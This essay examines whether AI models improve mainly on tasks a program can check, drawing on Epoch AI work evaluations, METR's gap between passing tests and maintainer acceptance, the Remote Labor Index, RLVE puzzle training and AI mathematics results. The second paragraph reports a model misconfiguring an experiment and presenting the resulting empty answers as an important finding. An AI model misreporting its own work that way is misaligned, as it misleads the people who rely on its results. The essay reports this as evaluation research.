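For many jobs, nobody could write the tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They marked the results against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on average.

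A model's average score can rise while it still finishes very few jobs, because work that misses important items has to go back for correction. Suppose a task has ten items and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It then meets all ten in about 1 task out of 74. At 82% per item, it meets all ten in about 1 task out of 7. To meet all ten in nine tasks out of ten, it would need about 99% on each item. Real items aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

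A simple automatic check would tend to miss the kind of mistakes the models made. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Its program ran and its numbers were presumably accurate, but the conclusion was wrong. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

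Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping a task that no longer separates the models is reasonable, but it makes the scores look lower because the average then covers only work that the models still fail at. Similarly, Epoch AI's list of open mathematics problems includes only those that nobody has solved.

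Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, its Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores on this index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. The two models were close on the benchmarks and level on the work tasks, so the two measures agreed at that point.

Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of a benchmark index. On Epoch AI's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

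The 17-point gap may not be due to checkability, because a single average can hide differences of any kind. In Lee's breakdown of the October scores, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, even though a program can mark most answers in both fields. If Epoch AI's tasks require some of the same skills as software engineering, differences in those skills could explain part of the November gap. The comparison is good evidence that one combined score is a poor guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence that checkability is the reason.

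Tests with human judges don't need a program that recognises good work, but they are biased towards tasks that can be fully specified in advance. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests that use realistic office and freelance work. They expect progress on these tests to go with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, because a test has to give every model the same complete assignment. Much of real work is finding out what the assignment is, and a model could do very well on all three tests without being able to do that.

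### Does training favour what can be checked?

Wei's verifier's law predicts that if developers train models mostly on tasks that a program can grade, the models should do better on those tasks than on other work. METR suggested the same explanation for its first result.

METR's second study covers models released over more than a year, which allows a rough check of whether training favours passing the tests. If it does, the gap between how often solutions pass the tests and how often maintainers accept them should widen over time. The gap widened by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, so chance is a serious possibility. When METR kept only the best models available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

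Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly moved, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality. In this short series, then, test results improved first and code quality followed within one version. That fits a weak form of the law, in which training on checkable tasks improves those tasks first but other tasks eventually catch up.

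The Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models improve only on work a program can check. It uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, even though no program can tell whether a client would accept an animation.

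Some of the early rise came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety introduced at the same time as newer models. Developers can also train models on similar work that needs human judgement, by paying people to rate drawings or having a model rate them. METR raised this possibility in 2025. If model judges give useful rewards for work that no program can mark, the gap between checkable and other work may not last.

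Progress is uneven even across tests that rely on judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the freelance score as the sign that Fable 5.2 can do things that were previously impossible, but also notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still leads on two other tests in which a judge rates the finished work. Whether a program can mark a test therefore doesn't predict which of these two models will do better on it.

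### What carries over from puzzles

Puzzles are an unrepresentative sample of work, but that wouldn't matter much if practice on them improved every other ability. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, looked for such transfer. They wrote 400 kinds of problem, each with a generator, a verifier and a difficulty setting. Many use constructions from earlier sections. In one, the generator differentiates a function and the solver must integrate the result. In another, the generator hides cells of a finished Sudoku grid.

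The difficulty adjusts itself during training:

1. For each kind of problem, the model starts with the easiest level.
2. When it gets at least 90% of the answers right at the hardest level it has reached, the program adds a harder one.
3. Once the range of levels becomes too wide, the program drops the easiest.

Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty fixed at a low range, the model eventually mastered those problems and stopped improving. When they used a very wide fixed range, most of the problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

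Zeng and colleagues started from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until its scores levelled off. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU-hours on their 400 kinds of problem raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours of its original training raised it by 0.49 points. They had not designed the problems to resemble the benchmarks, so the gain is real transfer, though modest.

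Researchers trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 kinds they had never seen. Every model did better with each larger collection. More practice at one kind of puzzle was no substitute for practice at different kinds, even though a single generator can produce endless problems. This suggests that a high score on one family of puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model will do on another, and that high scores on many unrelated families are better evidence of general reasoning.

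The six benchmarks cover competition mathematics, programming and logic, and a program can mark all the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on some checkable problems helps with others. It did not test whether the training also helps a model design a clear graphic or notice a faulty setting in its own experiment. Zeng and colleagues leave tasks such as creative writing to future work, because no algorithm can define the reward and it is unclear how to control the difficulty.

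Their paper also offers a little evidence about a job that is hard to check, which is building such problems. The team tried having leading models write new generators and verifiers. The models often struggled to find problems that are easier to check than to solve, and their verifiers weren't robust enough to handle the variety of answers a solver might give, so the team wrote all 400 problems by hand.

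### Counterexamples in AI mathematics

Mathematics is another place to look for a bias towards checkable answers. If AI systems succeed mainly when the answer is an object that a program can check, an unusually large share of their results should be counterexamples.

AI systems haven't relied on counterexamples more than people have when resolving prominent open problems. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at how people and AI systems had resolved those in the top 300. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Their share of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 21%. The two sets of AI results probably overlap, so these figures aren't independent.

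The difference between a fifth and a quarter means little, because even with a hundred AI results, chance could easily move the share by eight points in either direction. But the figures do rule out the large excess of counterexamples we would expect if AI mathematics were mostly a fast search for objects that pass a check.

This is weaker evidence against verifier's law than it first appears, because a general proof can be checkable too. For example, one of OpenAI's October results proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. (Under the full Riemann hypothesis, proved a month later, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.) The paper is 199 pages long, but as Leech and colleagues point out, the formal statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function,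 so a reader can quickly confirm that the computer checked the right claim. A developer can reward a model for a proof like that as automatically as for a counterexample.

Some counterexamples are hard to check, such as the exotic sphere that refuted the smooth Poincaré conjecture. Counting counterexamples therefore tests whether AI systems depend on easily checked objects. Testing whether they depend on checkability in general would require comparing mathematics with fields that have nothing like Lean, such as software and office work, where the evidence is mixed.

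OpenAI's release also shows how much the choice of problems affects a success rate. Its 372 results cover about 9% of the problems the model tried, whereas Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI says 63% of the results are complete solutions and another 27% settle only special cases.

### What a checked success guarantees

People who build checkable tests can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that a success sets a lower limit on ability. A model that produces a working attack on a cipher or a proof that Lean accepts was able to do so with the tools and budget it had, and disagreement among reviewers can't change that. Failure doesn't set an upper limit, because a short time limit, a content filter or an answer in the wrong format may have caused it. METR takes a similar view of its own results. It says forecasters should treat benchmarks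 as one piece of evidence among several, but doesn't say that benchmarks carry no information or that people should stop using them to compare models.

The reply is more convincing when the answer is valuable in itself than when it stands in for something else. Somebody who relies on a cipher needs to know that a program can recover the key, whether the attack exploits the design or a bug in the code. But passing unit tests matter to a maintainer only as a sign that the change is good, and in METR's study that sign was wrong about half the time.

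A lower limit also doesn't measure reliability, which matters more in some kinds of work than in others. A puzzle program could pick out Codex's rare successes from 1,000 attempts with almost no computation. If the task is to plan a study, someone has to read the plans, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will produce, on average, 99 bad plans before a good one.
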